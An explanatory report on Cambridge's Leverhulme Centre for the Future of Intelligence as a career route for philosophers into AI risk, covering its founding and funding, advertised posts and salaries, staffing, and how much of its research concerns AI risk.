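# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as a career route for philosophers into AI risk

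## How the centre was founded, and how it is funded and run

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge where philosophers study artificial intelligence alongside computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. It opened in October 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research. Huw Price and Stephen Cave, both philosophers by training, ran it in its early years, and Cave still has a leading role. This makes CFI an obvious option for philosophers who want to work on the dangers of advanced AI at a university.

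Those dangers are called AI risk, meaning the possibility of very large harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. AI ethics is the study of right and wrong in how people build and use AI, including fairness, accountability and effects on society. The two overlap, and CFI works on both, so a job there may involve a lot of AI risk or hardly any. Someone with a recent doctorate usually joins through a postdoc, a research job that is normally fixed-term and that Cambridge often calls Research Associate. A fixed-term post ends on a set date unless there is new funding, so anyone considering a job at CFI needs to know where its money comes from and how long it will last.

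### The founding

CFI grew out of an older Cambridge group, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's future such as climate change, disease, warfare and new technologies. The Leverhulme Trust had invited British universities to compete for a new kind of award, which would fund a research centre for up to ten years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, developed Cambridge's proposal. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) credits both CSER and CRASSH, the university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, and describes CFI as a stand-alone centre that would work closely with CSER.

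The university announced the grant on 3 December 2015. Price, a co-founder of CSER and then the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, became director. Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who works on machine learning, became his deputy. A month later the Leverhulme Trust (2016) introduced CFI as one of its first four research centres, alongside centres for forensic science at Dundee, functional materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield. A centre led by a philosopher was unusual in this group. According to the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, the trust asked for second-round bids that gave more weight to the humanities and social sciences, because many first-round proposals had relied on the physical and life sciences.

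The plan spread the work over four universities, with Cambridge as the hub and three partners as "spokes". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, named the spokes' leaders as the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the AI researchers Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Bostrom and Russell were already among the best-known people warning about advanced AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh described the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI as the core of the new centre, but said its remit would be broader than that of CSER, whose AI work concentrated on catastrophic risk and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). CFI would also work on nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons.

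The centre still needed an executive director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described hiring one as the first priority. The University of Cambridge advertised the role in a notice titled *Senior Research Associate*, as a full-time post from 1 October 2016. It sought someone with a relevant PhD and enough technical background to talk credibly with AI researchers. Cave took the job. According to XPRIZE's short biography *Stephen Cave*, he had earned a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge and then worked for the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat.

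People sometimes call Price and Cave the centre's cofounders. The trust made the award under Price's name, and he directed the centre from the start. Cave joined after the award and was a founder in the sense that he was the first to run the centre day to day. In that loose sense, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who developed the proposal, has at least as good a claim.

### What £10 million could buy

In the 2015 announcement, Ó hÉigeartaigh said he wanted to turn AI risk and related questions into a long-term field "in which the best talents can be expected to have lasting careers". About ten postdoc positions would open in several disciplines at Cambridge, Oxford, Berkeley, Imperial "and elsewhere", most likely from April 2017. The money would last ten years, and the centre would try to build longer-lasting funding on top of it.

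CFI's grant was £10 million over ten years. The Leverhulme Trust's ordinary project grants run for at most five years and £500,000, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024), so CFI had twenty times the money over twice the period. The grant averaged £1 million a year, shared among four universities. An even split would have given each of them £250,000 a year, but the partners have not published the actual split.

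The trust's rules allow a slightly finer estimate. In the 2018 round, a centre had to spend at least 75% of its budget on research staff, including research assistants, postgraduate students and replacement teaching for professors. Up to 25% could go on travel, computing and similar costs. The trust paid no overheads, so the host university had to provide the offices. If the same rules applied to CFI's earlier round, at least £750,000 a year went on staff. Divided among ten postdocs, that is £75,000 each for salary, pension and other employment costs, assuming none of it went on students or replacement teaching, though some could have. Ten postdocs across four universities, or two or three at each, seems a reasonable estimate of what the grant could fund.

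A postdoc's job could end years before the centre's ten-year grant did. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, written while he was academic director, Price called the grant the centre's core funding, meaning money for the centre as a whole. He described ten projects, each with an academic leader, most of which employed one or more postdocs. A postdoc therefore joined a project with its own lifespan. Someone who started in April 2017 on a three-year contract would have needed new money in 2020, with more than six years of the centre's grant still to run. Turning such a post into a lasting career depended largely on the further funding that Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to add. Some of it would have to be project funding, which pays for one piece of research and the posts tied to it.

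### Where CFI sits now

CFI and CSER are now sister centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), together with a third, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design* particulars, from early 2025, place ITH in the School of Arts and Humanities, alongside the Faculty of Philosophy and the faculties of Classics, English, Divinity and others. A philosopher who takes a job at CFI joins an interdisciplinary centre and does not automatically get a place in the Faculty of Philosophy, but the people at CSER who work on catastrophic risk are colleagues in the same institute. ITH is small. Its staff directory, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*, had 53 entries in May 2026 for all three centres and the support staff, including Sonja Amadae as director of CSER.

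Cave has succeeded Price as CFI's academic director and also co-directs ITH. His ITH role created a vacancy at CFI, so in October 2025 the University of Cambridge invited applications for an executive director to cover for him. The post, advertised as *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*, was for three days a week for one year from 1 January 2026 and was open only to existing Cambridge staff.

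Rachel Adams got the post and started at the beginning of January 2026, according to the university's notice. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's undated announcement, *Dr Rachel Adams*, gives her start only as "this week". Adams founded and leads the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on fair and inclusive ways to use and govern AI, so her background is closer to AI ethics and governance than to the questions about superintelligence that Bostrom and Russell brought to the original plan. On the advertised terms, her year ends at the end of December 2026. Cambridge has not publicly announced what happens after that.

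The partnership has also shrunk to Imperial and Berkeley, after losing Oxford. The Oxford side was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and its parent body, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) still listed Oxford as a partner in a job notice that closed in February 2023, but the University of Cambridge particulars of early 2025 did not. Oxford probably left because the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, though CFI has not published an explanation. This was a loss for anyone interested in AI risk, since the Oxford group was the partner most closely identified with the subject.

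### When the grant ends and what replaces it

Counted from the centre's opening in October 2016, the ten years ended in October 2026. Neither CFI nor the trust has published an end date for the funding, so it isn't publicly known whether it stopped then. The first research posts were not due until April 2017, so it's plausible that some of the grant was still unspent after ten years and that the trust let the centre carry it over. In September 2025, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *About the project* still described CFI as a centre with Leverhulme funding.

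No successor grant is on the public record either. A straightforward renewal would be surprising, because under the Leverhulme Trust's rules for the 2018 round, it would not normally award follow-on grants, and continuing a centre beyond its award would be on the initiative of the grant holder or the university. Since then the trust has spent its centre money on new centres. It chose three in March 2025, including one on the interactions between human life and artificial intelligence. That shows the trust is still interested in the subject, but the award does not fund CFI.

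CFI could in principle compete again. The next round opens in February 2027, with outline proposals due that June and no restriction on discipline, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*. But in 2018 each university could lead only one bid, and Glasgow has the same limit for 2027, so CFI's proposal would probably have to be chosen over every other one from Cambridge first. The 2018 rules also excluded centres that duplicated existing work on a similar scale, which would make it hard to propose the same centre again. The trust took applications for its last round in 2024 and decided in March 2025. At that pace, a 2027 bid would bring in no money before 2028, well over a year after the first grant's tenth anniversary.

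What CFI appears to have instead is a mixture of smaller sources:

- **Donations.** On a fundraising page that was live in September 2026, the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the university was looking for philanthropists and companies to support the centre. It gave no target and no list of gifts already in hand.
- **Teaching.** CFI runs two master's programmes. When it advertised a permanent assistant professorship in early 2025, it gave student demand for teaching and supervision as one reason for the post. The university has not published how much of the fee income reaches the centre.
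- **Outside research grants.** These pay for particular projects and the posts attached to them. The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, a list of humanities and social science awards, had entries for CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI in November 2026 but none for CFI, and no Leverhulme centre grant. The university calls the list a sample and invites researchers to add missing awards, so the gap is weak evidence.
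- **Fellowships that researchers win for themselves.** The trust's Early Career Fellowships, for people who have not yet held an established academic post, pay half the salary of a three-year job, and the university pays the rest. The trust plans to reduce the university's share. It had 697 applications in 2024.

Teaching seems the most likely of these to support permanent jobs, because grants end but new students arrive every year. It also changes the jobs, because someone whose post depends on a master's programme has to teach it.

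The centre's leaders clearly know that they need money. The 2025 notice included fundraising among the executive director's duties, and a fuller copy, Jobijoba's *Research professor and executive director*, added planning for the centre's long-term development and its "funding strategy". Much of the responsibility for planning and raising money for the period after the grant therefore went to someone on a part-time, one-year contract, in the year the grant's ten years ended. Cave provides some continuity as academic director. Even so, a philosopher with an offer from CFI in late 2026 should ask which budget pays for the post, when that money runs out, and whether anyone has applied for more.

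## The posts on offer and what they require

Funding for a place at CFI depends mostly on the kind of place. Master's students pay fees or find a scholarship. Research assistants and postdocs often depend on outside money for a single project, and their contracts tend to last a year or two. The permanent jobs involve a lot of teaching. All salaries below are full-time annual rates at the date of each advertisement, and Cambridge has raised its pay scales since the older advertisements appeared.

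### Master's courses and the PhD

CFI teaches two master's courses. The MSt (Master of Studies) in AI Ethics and Society is a two-year, part-time course, and many of its students already have careers in technology, government, finance or health. Students come to Cambridge for four separate weeks and do the rest online. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*, applicants typically need a 2.1 (an upper second-class degree), but relevant professional experience can make up for a lower one. The course has about 65 places, with four applicants for each. Applications for the September 2027 start close on 25 February 2027.

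The listing site Mastersportal gives the fee as £26,136 a year for home students and £39,198 for international students. Cambridge quotes a total for the whole course, so those figures may cover both years, and applicants should check before they budget.

The MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms is a better fit for a philosopher who wants an academic career. It takes nine months full-time, and students write two research essays and a dissertation of up to 12,000 words, each with one-to-one supervision. The assessments aren't tied to particular modules, so a student can spend most of the year on AI risk. The Leverhulme Centre's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms* lists AI safety and governance as one possible focus and includes alignment and existential risk among the topics taught. Whatuni's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms* lists a home fee of £10,356, which is worth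 checking with Cambridge.

For entry in October 2025, the University of Cambridge asked for a high 2.1 in any discipline. Applicants for October 2027 must confirm that they have or expect a First, or argue for an exception. They also send two writing samples of 2,500 to 5,000 words each. Cambridge's application instructions give the closing date for that intake as 8 December 2026, but its course overview gives 28 February 2027. CFI's course page also puts the final deadline in December, so it's safest to work to the earlier date.

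A postdoc requires a doctorate, so neither master's is enough. CFI now has its own PhD in AI and Society, and the University of Cambridge names philosophy among the backgrounds it will consider. It requires a good 2.1 and calls a master's "highly desirable". Applications for October 2027 close on 4 May 2027, but the course funding deadline is 8 December 2026.

### Research assistants

In summer 2025 CFI advertised two research assistant posts on Desirable Digitalisation, a joint programme with the University of Bonn on social justice and sustainability in technology. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funds the programme. The full-time salary for both posts was £32,546 to £35,116, paid pro rata, and funding was initially for 12 months.

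One assistant would work one day a week on AI policy and design, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant in AI Policy and Design Practice (Part Time, Fixed Term)* (2025). That comes to about £6,500 a year at the bottom of the pay scale. The other could work up to half-time on subjects such as the sustainability of AI and the political history of computing, and the University of Cambridge (2025) asked for a postgraduate qualification, finished or in progress, in politics, sociology, media studies or a related field. Philosophy wasn't listed, but people from other fields could apply if they had relevant work experience.

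A post advertised in August 2024 would have suited a philosopher better. The University of Cambridge (2024) sought a part-time assistant for Claire Benn's research on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, at £29,605 to £33,966 pro rata, again for 12 months. Jobs like these make sense alongside a master's or a doctorate. They give a student a working relationship with a senior researcher, but very few people could live on the pay from one.

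### Postdocs and the projects that pay for them

A postdoc at CFI usually joins a project whose leaders have already chosen the research question and look for the skills it requires. CFI's advertisements from 2023 and 2024 show how much this limits the posts open to philosophers.

In April 2023 the centre sought a postdoc for a two-year project with the OECD, an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries. The project would compare what AI systems can do with what particular jobs demand, to find out which jobs AI might automate. The University of Cambridge's *Research Associate to Kinds of intelligence (Fixed Term)* offered a contract for the full two years. In November 2023, the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Research Associate (Fixed Term)* advertised another 24-month post on nearly the same subject, this time with the consulting firm Accenture. Cambridge described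 both projects as collaborations and did not say who was paying.

Between the two, CFI recruited for RECOG-AI, a project to build better tests of AI capabilities. The University of Cambridge's *Postdoctoral Research Associate (Fixed Term)* names DARPA, the US military's research agency, as the funder. All three projects drew mainly on computer science and psychology. The subject might well appeal to a philosopher, because testing what AI systems can do is useful for work on AI risk, but candidates with experimental or programming experience would have had a clear advantage.

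In August 2024, the University of Cambridge (2024) advertised a postdoc, at £36,024 to £44,263, on a project about major transitions in the evolution of cognition. It gave philosophy as its first example of a suitable PhD. But the job was to turn theories about those transitions into artificial agents, or tests for such agents, in a virtual environment called Animal-AI. Candidates therefore needed experience of deep reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by reward, or something similar, and few philosophers have that experience. CFI was hiring two people for the project, and the other job may have been more theoretical.

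These are only a handful of advertisements, so CFI may also have had openings for more traditional philosophers. Still, someone who wants to choose their own question should also look at fellowships such as the Leverhulme Trust's Early Career Fellowships, where the applicant proposes the project.

### One postdoc from advertisement to last day

CFI's most relevant recent opening for a philosopher was a postdoc on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have consciousness or moral status, or that people treat as having them. Lucius Caviola leads the project, which studies how people make moral judgements about such systems. The University of Cambridge's *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026) was open for applications from 6 to 22 February 2026. The job paid £37,694 to £46,049 for two years from May 2026, with no teaching duties and some money for conferences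 and workshops. Cambridge didn't name the funder.

A philosopher who already runs experiments could make a good case for this post, but having only written conceptual papers about machine consciousness would almost certainly not be enough. Applicants needed a PhD, finished or nearly so, in psychology, cognitive science or "a related field", which could include philosophy. They also needed expertise in an area such as moral psychology and a strong understanding of the philosophy of AI consciousness. The post also required advanced statistics, experimental psychology, and experience of tools such as Qualtrics, for running surveys, and R, for analysing data.

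Whoever took the job has to start looking for the next one early. CFI's last round of permanent hiring gives a realistic calendar. According to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* (2024), the post opened on 17 December 2024 and closed on 2 February 2025, with interviews planned for March and a start on 1 September. If later rounds keep to those dates, and the postdoc began on 1 May 2026, the two years look like this:

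| Date | Months into the contract | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | 0 | The postdoc starts |
| Mid-December 2026 to early February 2027 | 7 to 9 | Applications for jobs starting in September 2027 |
| Mid-December 2027 to early February 2028 | 19 to 21 | Applications for jobs starting in September 2028 |
| 30 April 2028 | 24 | The contract ends |
| 1 September 2028 | – | The next job starts, after four months without pay |

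The latest sensible time to apply for a permanent job is therefore around month 19, and even a successful applicant would then go four months without a salary. The lost pay would be about £12,600 before tax at the bottom of the postdoc scale. Avoiding the gap means applying between months seven and nine and giving up the last eight months of the contract. Few people have new publications by then, so most would be relying mainly on their doctoral work.

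A second postdoc would be easier to time. This one took about three months from advertisement to start date, so its holder could apply for a similar post as late as February 2028, but only if a suitable project is hiring then.

### Teaching posts

Of CFI's recent posts, the one most clearly meant for a philosopher was a half-time teaching job. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Fellow (Ethics and Data)* (2024) called for a background in philosophical ethics, with a specialisation in the ethics of technology, AI and data. The fellow would supervise dissertations, lead online discussions, teach at the residential weeks and mark students' work. Candidates needed a degree and some university teaching experience, but not a doctorate. The full-time salary scale was £34,866 to £45,163, so the half-time post paid roughly £17,400 to £22,600. The initial contract ran from February 2025 to 13 September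 2026, and Cambridge has not announced whether it extended the post.

In August 2024, the University of Cambridge (2024) advertised a bigger job, a full-time post as assistant teaching professor at £45,585 to £57,696. Philosophy was one of several acceptable fields. Candidates had to have done research on AI or technology and to show experience of developing and leading courses. The contract was initially for only 12 months.

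CFI's most recent teaching vacancy suited philosophers less well. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate in AI and Society/Ethics* (2026), open from 24 June to 19 July, was listed under the Faculty of Philosophy. A philosopher with a PhD in AI ethics could apply, but CFI preferred areas such as political economy, policy studies and the anthropology or sociology of AI. The post was four days a week from September 2026, at £35,608 to £46,049 pro rata. It covered for an absent member of staff for a year at most, and would end sooner if that person returned.

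Older notices offered even fewer hours. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Fellows x 3 (Part Time, Fixed Term)* advertised two-year contracts at CFI for three teaching fellows, at between a fifth and a third of full-time. CFI also advertised on PhilJobs, a jobs board for philosophers, for two people to lead the MSt together. The University of Cambridge's *Course Co-Leader* offered each half-time work for three years at £41,526 to £52,559 pro rata. Both notices are undated. Some MSt teachers have worked for the university's Institute of Continuing Education instead of CFI, as in the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Teaching Professor* vacancy of June 2024, so it makes sense for applicants to check both employers.

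### Assistant research professors

Assistant research professors rank above postdocs. CFI has not published standard terms for this grade, so its pay, contract length and entry requirements are unclear. CFI's staff page uses the older-sounding title of senior research fellow for what seems to be the same job, which suggests that some assistant research professors were promoted internally.

Some of the money probably comes from projects. Eleanor Drage and Tomasz Hollanek, who both hold the grade, supervised one of the Mercator research assistants. A philosopher who gets an offer at this level should find out whether the contract has an end date, because having "professor" in the title doesn't guarantee that the post is permanent.

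### Permanent posts

In December 2024 CFI advertised two permanent assistant professorships, one in AI and ethical design and one in the social science of AI. Both paid £46,485 to £58,596. Appointments like these run to retirement age, subject to a five-year probation. The University of Cambridge allows one term of research leave for every six terms worked.

Successful candidates would help lead both master's courses, design modules, supervise students and take part in admissions. They would also publish research, seek outside grants and help develop the centre. Cambridge wanted a PhD, publications suited to the applicant's career stage and the ability to win funding. Knowledge of particular AI systems was desirable but not essential.

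Cambridge created both jobs partly to meet student demand. Even if Mastersportal's £26,136 is the fee for the whole MSt and all 65 students pay the home rate, each intake would bring in about £1.7 million, though CFI may get only part of that. The Leverhulme grant, by comparison, averages £1 million a year.

The social science post required a PhD in the social sciences, which ruled out anyone whose only doctorate was in philosophy. It also required experience of designing and running qualitative or quantitative research, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI*. The ethical design post was formally open to any relevant background, but Cambridge looked for practical knowledge of areas such as interaction design and prototyping. The Institute for Technology and Humanity later announced that the design post had gone to Dorian Peters, who researches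 human-computer interaction, and the social science post to Caviola, who works on moral psychology and the societal impact of AI.

Another permanent job, shared between CFI and the Department of Engineering, followed in July 2025. The University of Cambridge's *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025) listed AI safety among the possible research areas. The job was for a machine learning researcher who would also teach on an engineering master's, and the salary was £46,735 to £59,139. In May 2026, nobody on ITH's academic staff list had that title at CFI.

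Some assistant professorships at Cambridge are fixed-term. CFI's post in AI policy and law was fixed-term in the University of Cambridge's undated *Assistant Professorship in the policy or law of AI, data and algorithms*, although its holder would co-lead the MPhil. Christoph Winter, who also founded the Institute for Law & AI, is now CFI's assistant professor of law and AI, according to the Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Dr Christoph Winter*. He was probably appointed to that post, but there is no public information on whether his contract still has an end date. CSER has also offered fixed-term posts at the same rank, most recently in the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025), with a salary of £47,389 to £59,966.

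In August 2022, Chang (2022), in *faculty positions in Cambridge on the ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms*, told a mailing list for philosophers of science that CFI was hiring two assistant professors in that field. This seems to be the closest CFI has come to a permanent opening for a philosopher, but Chang didn't mention the contract type, so it isn't clear that the jobs were permanent. None of the three permanent vacancies since December 2024 was in philosophy or ethics as such. A philosopher who wants to stay at CFI permanently would therefore probably need a second speciality or have to wait for another post like those of 2022.

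### How many people hold each kind of post

CFI had 20 academic staff on 12 May 2026. This counts everyone whose job title mentions CFI in *Academic staff*, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's directory of 27 people across its three centres. The table groups the 20 by the titles the institute gave them.

| Grade | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Director or programme director, with no academic grade listed | 5 | Rachel Adams, Stephen Cave, Maya Indira Ganesh, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Adrian Weller |
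| Associate professor | 1 | Claire Benn |
| University assistant professor | 3 | Lucius Caviola, Dorian Peters, Christoph Winter |
| Associate teaching professor and assistant research professor | 1 | Jonnie Penn |
| Assistant research professor | 4 | Eleanor Drage, Tomasz Hollanek, Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, Lorenzo Pacchiardi |
| Future Leaders Fellow, a scheme of the national funder UKRI | 1 | Beryl Pong |
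| Research fellow, research associate or senior research associate | 5 | Jonathan Prunty, Adrià Segarra, Aisha Sobey, Jacob Stegenga, Apolline Taillandier |

Only Peters and Caviola are in posts that Cambridge clearly advertised as permanent, though others may have permanent contracts too. Cave has a philosophy doctorate, but the directory doesn't list degrees, so it doesn't show how many of the other 19 have one. It also leaves out the centre's research assistants and teaching fellows, which makes CFI look a little smaller and more senior than it is.

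Besides its own staff, CFI lists dozens of associate fellows around the world who collaborate with them, about 20 student fellows, and a few visiting scholars and students. At least four of the associate fellows used to be research staff, so the title can be a way to stay connected after a contract ends. CFI doesn't publish the pay, length or entry requirements for these positions, and it is safest to assume they are unpaid unless CFI confirms otherwise.

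## What philosophers do at the centre and how much of it concerns AI risk

At least four of the 20 academics at CFI in May 2026 are philosophers: Stephen Cave, Claire Benn, Jacob Stegenga and Adrià Segarra. Others, such as Marta Halina and Tom McClelland in the Department of History and Philosophy of Science, do philosophy under the centre's name but have their main jobs elsewhere in Cambridge. These philosophers write mostly about minds, ethics and the way people think about AI. Perhaps a quarter of the centre's research is about AI risk, and computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers do most of that work.

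### From separate projects to five programmes

CFI began with separate projects. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* named six of them when the centre opened in October 2016. By September 2025, CFI listed five broad programmes: Kinds of Intelligence, AI: Futures and Responsibility, AI: Narratives and Justice, AI: Trust and Society, and AI: Innovation & Praxis. Kinds of Intelligence is the only one of those six projects that survives under its old name. The other five are archived in CFI's *Completed Projects*.

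CFI hasn't published a map from the old projects to the new programmes, so the last column below matches them by subject.

| Project in 2016 | Its question | Closest current work |
|---|---|---|
| The value alignment problem | How can designers stop AI systems from accidentally acting against human values? | Safety, security and risk, part of AI: Futures and Responsibility |
| Policy and responsible innovation | How can technologists and policymakers develop AI responsibly together? | Governance, ethics and responsible innovation, also part of AI: Futures and Responsibility |
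| Kinds of intelligence | What forms does intelligence take in humans, other animals and machines? | The programme of the same name |
| Agents and persons | Could AI be an agent or a person, and what would that mean for human persons? | Work on consciousness and digital minds |
| Autonomous weapons | How could governments regulate them? | A project on drones in AI: Narratives and Justice |
| Science, value and the future of intelligence | Which values do scientists bring to the study of intelligence? | No obvious successor |

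Philosophers were prominent in the early projects. According to the University of Cambridge, Halina led Kinds of Intelligence, with Henry Shevlin and Karina Vold as postdocs. Rune Nyrup, who has a doctorate in philosophy of science, was the postdoc on science and value, according to CSaP's *Dr Rune Nyrup*. Two other philosophers of science, Anna Alexandrova and Stephen John, led projects until March 2020.

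Philosophers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) are unevenly spread across its programmes. Kinds of Intelligence, which Shevlin directed from April 2023 to June 2026, is still the most natural fit for them. *AI: Futures and responsibility*, the programme closest to AI risk, has fewer. Of the 14 people listed there in September 2025, including past staff, only Cave and Shevlin clearly have philosophy doctorates, and neither mainly researches catastrophe. A philosopher working on AI risk at CFI would therefore have plenty of colleagues interested in the subject, but few who approach it as philosophers.

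### What the philosophers have produced

One of the centre's clearest philosophical contributions on AI risk is an early paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), in which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what might go wrong if governments and companies came to see AI development as a race. They identified three dangers. Talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes rivals suspicious and cooperation harder. A real race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety. And if somebody won, the winner might hold a dangerous amount of power. They recommended that researchers describe AI as a shared project instead.

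This paper is about whether developers will take the time to use the methods a computer scientist might develop to make a given system safer. It treats the way people describe the situation as one influence on that decision. It has no data, so it can't show how much such talk matters compared with money or military pressure.

Later work in the same programme is more empirical. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. They found that AI races tended to destabilise the games and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These findings are facilitators' observations of people playing a game, so they are better for finding possible problems than for predicting what real governments will do. Shahar Avin trained as a philosopher of science and works at CSER.

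**Animal and machine minds.** According to the University of Cambridge, Halina's main question is how best to understand nonhuman minds, whether animal or artificial. In *Animal Minds* (2024) she examines whether animals can reason about things they can't observe, and whether the usual experiments can show it. An ape that looks for food behind a screen may have worked out that the food is there, or it may have learned that looking behind screens usually leads to food. Both explanations predict this behaviour, so a good experiment has to include a situation where their predictions differ.

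The same problem arises in testing AI, and Halina has worked on it with a psychologist, Lucy Cheke, and a computer scientist, Matthew Crosby. Their paper *"Low-Level" Cognitive Skills* describes the method behind the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition. The organisers took tasks from research on animals and rebuilt them in a virtual world from a small number of objects. Competitors could train their AI agents on all the objects but never saw the test tasks, so an agent that had only memorised solutions would fail. One of the skills tested was object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight.

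Voudouris and colleagues (2022), including Halina, then gave such tasks to children aged six to ten as well as to AI agents from the competition. The children and the agents did about equally well at basic navigation. The agents did much worse when they had to take a detour or keep track of a hidden object. AI has improved a lot since 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful, because anyone testing a system for a dangerous ability also has to work out what a pass or a fail proves.

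CFI's philosophers have written more about consciousness and moral status than about catastrophic risk. In *How Could We Know When a Robot Was a Moral Patient?* (2021), Shevlin asked what evidence would show that an AI system's interests matter morally. He considered people's intuitions, the system's intelligence, its desires and autonomy, signs of sentience, and behaviour like that of beings that already count morally. He found problems with all of these but defended a version of the last, arguing that a machine deserves moral consideration to the extent that it shares cognitive mechanisms with animals that deserve it.

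McClelland is much less hopeful about the evidence. In his profile, *Tom McClelland*, he describes himself as agnostic about whether artificial consciousness is possible. His paper *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness* (2025) argues that what scientists know about consciousness comes from studying living organisms, and that nobody can safely extend those findings to machines. He thinks people who expect conscious AI and people who rule it out both claim more than the evidence supports.

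The disagreement is over whether a mechanism that accompanies consciousness in an animal would also accompany it in a computer. Shevlin's approach gives engineers something to look for, but it works only if the answer is at least roughly yes. He has since discussed this question further in a forthcoming reply to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. It is a philosophical question whether the mechanisms a computer scientist finds in a model are a good reason to protect it.

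Work on digital minds is growing at CFI. In *Cambridge Digital Minds*, the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced an initiative led by Lucius Caviola that brings philosophers together with social scientists, AI researchers and policymakers. In August 2026 Cambridge hosted a week-long fellowship for 15 people who wanted careers in the field, with two days on its philosophical and technical foundations, according to *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship (Aug 3–9, Cambridge University)*.

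**Ethics and justice.** In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) distinguished anthropomorphism, in which users see human qualities in a robot, from anthropomimesis, in which developers build humanlike features into it. The two are often confused. The paper is short and reports no experiment, but the distinction matters for deciding who is responsible. If people grow attached to a chatbot because its maker gave it a warm voice and a personality, telling users to be more careful doesn't address the maker's design choices.

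Other philosophers at CFI have worked on more familiar problems of fairness. Nyrup has written about AI that discriminates by age, and CFI's page on him, *Rune Nyrup*, quotes his and his co-authors' conclusion that there was very little auditing or regulatory oversight of such systems. This work is useful AI ethics but has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

### Why the centre joins near-term and long-term concerns

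CFI researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh defended this mixture in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019). They argued that people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about far more capable future systems were wrong to divide into two camps, because the problems are connected. A method that makes current systems more transparent or reliable, for example, may help with later ones.

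The same goes for rules. AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Futures and foresight* particularly emphasises the norms and governance that people establish now, because future problems can become urgent quickly. For example, a government with no experience of auditing hiring algorithms would probably struggle to audit a system that could help someone make a weapon.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), when Whittlestone was a researcher at CFI. They argued that the labels mix up four separate differences:

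- whether the work is about current AI or much more advanced AI
- whether the effects are immediate or last a long time
- how certain the effects are
- how extreme they could be

A project can be "near-term" on one of these and "long-term" on another. For example, research on today's language models could be about an uncertain but extreme misuse of them.

This argument makes a good case for having both kinds of researcher at one centre, but it's less helpful for deciding how many of each to hire. A centre could use it to justify almost any mix of the two, even though only some present-day problems are closely connected to AI risk.

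### How much of the work is about AI risk

Much of CFI's research is AI ethics or cultural study, which is the obvious objection to it as a route into AI risk. The centre's *AI: Narratives and Justice* covers stories about intelligent machines, the history of AI, gender, race and colonialism. Its *AI: Innovation & Praxis* includes projects on digital wellbeing and on AI in city streets, as well as a toolkit for developers of "high-risk" AI. The toolkit is about the EU's AI Act, which uses that term for applications such as hiring and credit scoring, not to mean a risk of catastrophe.

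The plan for CFI that Ó hÉigeartaigh announced in 2015 was already broad, but the long-term safety of AI was supposed to be its core. That focus is harder to see in the current programmes. There is no official figure for the share of CFI's work that concerns AI risk, so the best available estimate comes from several rough counts.

| Basis | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes mainly about long-term safety, September 2025 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
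| The same, plus Kinds of Intelligence because it tests AI capabilities | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Academic staff with a clear public role in work on AI risk, May 2026 | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| News items about AI risk on the institute's homepage, April to July 2026 | 1 of 6 | 17% |

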